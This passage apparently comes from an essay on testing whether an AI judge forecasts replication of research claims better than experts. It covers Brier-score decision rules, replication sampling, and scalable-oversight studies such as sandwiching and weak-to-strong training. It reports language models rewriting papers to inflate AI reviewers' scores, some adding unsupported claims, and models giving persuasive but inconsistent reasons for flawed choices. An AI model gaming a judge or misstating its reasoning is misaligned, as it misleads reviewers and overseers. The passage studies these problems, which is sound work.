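The organisers need to decide in advance how large a lead would matter. Suppose they choose 0.03, where the lead is the panel's Brier score minus the AI's. With 300 claims, they could use this rule:

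| 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 | The AI forecasts better |
| Entirely below 0.03 | The AI has no useful lead |
| Includes both 0 and 0.03 | Undecided |

Without the second row, a developer could call every disappointing result inconclusive and try again. If the difference between the two judges' squared gaps has a standard deviation of 0.2 across claims, the test has about a 74% chance of giving the first verdict when the true lead is 0.03, and the same chance of giving the second when there is no lead. Beating the panel but not the p-value rule would mainly show that the panel forecast badly.

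### Replicating the claims in dispute

A replication would reveal more about which judge is better when the AI and the experts disagree more about whether it will succeed. If the AI gives a claim probability a of replicating and the experts give it probability e, the AI's lead on that claim is (e − o)² − (a − o)², where o is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The lead after a success differs from the lead after a failure by twice the gap between a and e.

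| AI | Experts | AI's lead if the claim replicates | AI's lead if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 60% | 50% | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Organisers should therefore commission replications of the claims on which the AI and the experts disagree most. If both give a claim a 50% chance of replicating, the outcome can't show which is the better judge. Holzmeister and colleagues mention the option of replicating claims priced near 50%, but their reason is that researchers would learn the most about the claims themselves.

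Replicating only disputed claims gives a distorted picture of overall accuracy. In the larger version of the earlier example, with 390 claims, the results would be:

| Claims | Number | AI right | Experts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 90 | 67% | 33% |
| Agreed | 300 | 80% | 80% |
| All | 390 | 77% | 69% |

Results from the disputed claims alone would make the experts look worse than a coin toss and put the AI's lead at 33 points instead of 8. They would also leave out the 60 claims that both judges got wrong. To correct this, the organisers could replicate all 90 disputed claims and a random 60 of the other 300, counting each sampled claim five times. That takes 150 replications instead of 390, but the estimates of overall accuracy are less precise.

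Holzmeister and colleagues faced a similar problem in their decision market, where prices determined most of the replications. They randomly picked 2 of the 17 experiments with middling prices to replicate, and paid 8.5 tokens per correct share for those two instead of 1. A 2-in-17 chance of 8.5 tokens is worth 1 token on average, the same as a correct share in an experiment that was certain to be replicated.

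The same weights can correct the overall replication rate, but two random picks are too few for a reliable correction. Fourteen of the 26 replications succeeded (54%), and both random picks failed. Counting each random pick 8.5 times lowers the estimate for all 41 experiments to 34%, but it would have been 55% if one of the two had succeeded. A comparison between AI and experts needs a much larger random sample.

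### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training

AI researchers had already been looking for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, a problem known as scalable oversight. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which the AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

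Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could question a chatbot that often made mistakes. An existing answer key replaced the experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
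|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but they were overconfident. Pooled exam answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time. The experiment was also easier than real supervision, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. The team left out 2 of the 10 participants, who had scored higher without the model than the model did alone.

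Sandwiching assumes that the experts know the right answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) makes the same assumption, since it aims to bring non-experts' supervision close to expert level. Experts can no longer grade an AI that may be better than they are. Researchers could instead grade it against replication outcomes, and then test whether experts forecast those outcomes better with the AI's help than without it.

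*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, used a weaker AI model in place of human supervisors. The researchers trained a stronger model on the weaker one's answers, including its mistakes, and tested whether the stronger model could outperform the weaker one. It generally did, possibly because it already had the relevant knowledge and the training drew it out. The researchers needed correct answers to test for this improvement, though not to train the stronger model.

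Later theory has clarified when this works. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the student, and that too much training makes the student overfit to the teacher's answers. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as they disagree. Without those assumptions, the student could disagree because it is worse than the teacher, and we would need correct answers to know which is better.

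*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) requires less of the experts. It assumes that they can reliably rule out a wrong answer to a question outside their specialty, even though they may not know the right one. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI picks the excluded option 10% of the time, it is wrong about 30% of the time. The method doesn't help with replication forecasts, because ruling out "it will fail" is the same as predicting success.

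### Does the skill carry over to judgments without outcomes?

Many important judgments never have a clear outcome to check them against. Researchers can't test a theory's worth by running a replication, for example. An argument that a system is safe enough to use is almost as hard to check. If one expert puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, a year without a disaster is almost equally likely under both estimates.

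Skill at predicting replications probably carries over, to some extent, to judging claims that can't be checked this way. An AI that predicts replications better than is possible from p-values alone is probably detecting flaws in study design, such as a poor comparison group or an unreliable measure. The same ability would help it find weak steps in a theory or a safety argument. Practice on claims with known outcomes could also teach it how much confidence different kinds of evidence deserve.

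A judge can forecast replications well by learning which kinds of effect tend to reappear, but that knowledge may be useless for judging other research. It can also score well on results that replicate only because the original study and the replication share a flaw, such as more people dropping out of one group than the other. Theories are also hard to judge because their value may emerge slowly. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced.

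In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested a skill somewhere between the two. They reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and had an AI model add one flaw to a copy of each, typically changing about 2% of the text. Other models then picked the sounder design from each of 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both orders of presentation in 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. When models scored each proposal separately, which is closer to reviewing a manuscript, Opus 5 ranked the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

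The models often preferred flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Those preferences are poorly suited to judging an original theory. The answer key is also imperfect, since human validators' verdicts suggest that only about 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In most disputed cases, the validators agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. Ebadian and colleagues note that researchers can settle some design choices only by running both versions.

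Judgments of quality are even harder to verify. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific problems, used checklists that scientists had helped define before seeing the AI-written papers. An automated grader using the checklists matched all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper had followed its assigned direction, but only about 69% of the expert verdicts it covered on scientific quality and impact. Because both figures measure agreement with experts, the lower one doesn't show whether the grader or the experts were wrong.

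Researchers could test whether skill at forecasting replications carries over to other judgments about research. They would rank many AI systems on replication forecasts and then on tasks with a different kind of answer, such as finding planted design flaws or predicting whether a theory will hold in a new setting. If the rankings were similar among systems of equal general ability, researchers would have some reason to trust the best systems on judgments that weren't tested. Even then, the result would be indirect evidence for a safety argument about rare disasters.

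### What happens when authors aim at the score?

Authors have little reason to write for an AI judge that is only part of an experiment, but they have more reason if its scores affect publication. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave language models 60 conference papers with their AI reviews and told the models to rewrite the papers without running new experiments. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper.

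Many of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or emphatic words, but some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support. Clearer writing might deserve a slightly higher review score, but it can't make an effect more likely to exist, so a test using replication forecasts would be easier to interpret. If the same rewriting raised the judge's probability that the timetable claim would replicate from 40% to 60%, the judge would be responding to the wording.

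Baumann and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't write reviews unless it resists this kind of gaming and preserves the variety of opinion among human reviewers. They worry mainly that AI errors are correlated. A single rewriting method can raise scores from several AI models, whereas an author who learns to impress one human reviewer gains little with the next.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, agrees that gaming is a serious problem but argues that no AI reviewer can fully resist it. Any system that rewards detectable signs of quality gives authors a reason to work on those signs and neglect other aspects of quality. If a journal rewarded predicted replicability, the timetable researcher might run a huge study of something obvious, such as whether studying raises marks, instead of finding out why timetables help.

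Hullman mainly argues against the view that AI can use replicability, robustness and preregistration to pick out credible research. She accepts AI checks for fake citations, plagiarism and results that don't follow from the data, but objects to ranking or rejecting papers by signs whose meaning changes with context. For example, an AI model may beat its rivals in every replication only because its training data included the test questions.

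Hullman also uses a statistical model fitted to the 2015 psychology project to calculate how much a replication would help a reviewer decide whether the original study had at least 80% power to detect the true effect, or whether it got the effect's direction right.

| What the reviewer knows | Right about power | Right about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rates | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Whether the original was significant | 84.3% | 78.3% |
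| Whether an exact replication succeeded | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Neither result changes the reviewer's yes-or-no answer about direction, because the original direction is still more likely right than wrong after a failed replication. A failure should still make the reviewer less confident, which would be useful to someone who needed a probability. The calculation therefore shows that the value of a replication depends on the decision being made.

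This argument counts more against using replication forecasts to filter studies than against using replication outcomes to score judgments of them. An author can't make an independent replication succeed by rewriting the paper. But an AI that outperformed experts in a fair test would be an obvious choice for filtering studies, and its accuracy could then fall as authors adapted. Hullman recommends that developers state what a score is meant to measure, which decision it should inform, when it will be misleading and how authors may respond to it.

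Using the AI's score to train a model that writes papers could make gaming worse, because the model could try thousands of versions and keep whatever raised the score. Before anyone adopts an AI judge, testers should rewrite papers without changing their evidence and measure how much the forecasts change. After adoption, the organisers should keep replicating a random sample of new papers, including some with low scores. If the forecasts become less accurate, authors may have learned to exploit the judge.

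### Can anyone check the AI's reasons?

Experts will want to know why the AI overruled them. Some reasons are easy to check, such as a sample size that differs between the text and a table, but others depend on judgment. Kim and colleagues built AI systems that check each criticism in a review against the paper and predict how two experts would jointly rate it. These systems could help sort through long reviews, but predicting what experts would say can't settle a dispute in which the experts may be wrong.

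A convincing explanation is not enough either. In *Tampered ML*, models gave persuasive reasons for choosing flawed designs. One criticised a proposal for leaving failed cases out of its calculation, then praised that omission when the designs appeared in the opposite order. The more capable models often identified the planted flaw but did not weigh it consistently. When they picked the sounder design in only one order, their reasoning for that choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time.

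The protocol could test whether the AI's reasons are useful. After submitting their forecasts, some experts would read the AI's reasons, while others would read equally fluent reasons for the opposite conclusion. Both groups would then revise their probabilities. If the AI's reasons contain insight, the first group's Brier score should improve on the disputed claims. The second group's revisions would show how easily good writing sways experts. It sometimes swayed participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, who accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

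Replicators can also test a specific reason the AI gives for doubting a claim. Suppose it doubts the timetable claim because the timetable group also got help from a tutor. Replicators could give both groups the same time with the tutor and have only one group write timetables. If the AI is right, the difference in marks should largely disappear.
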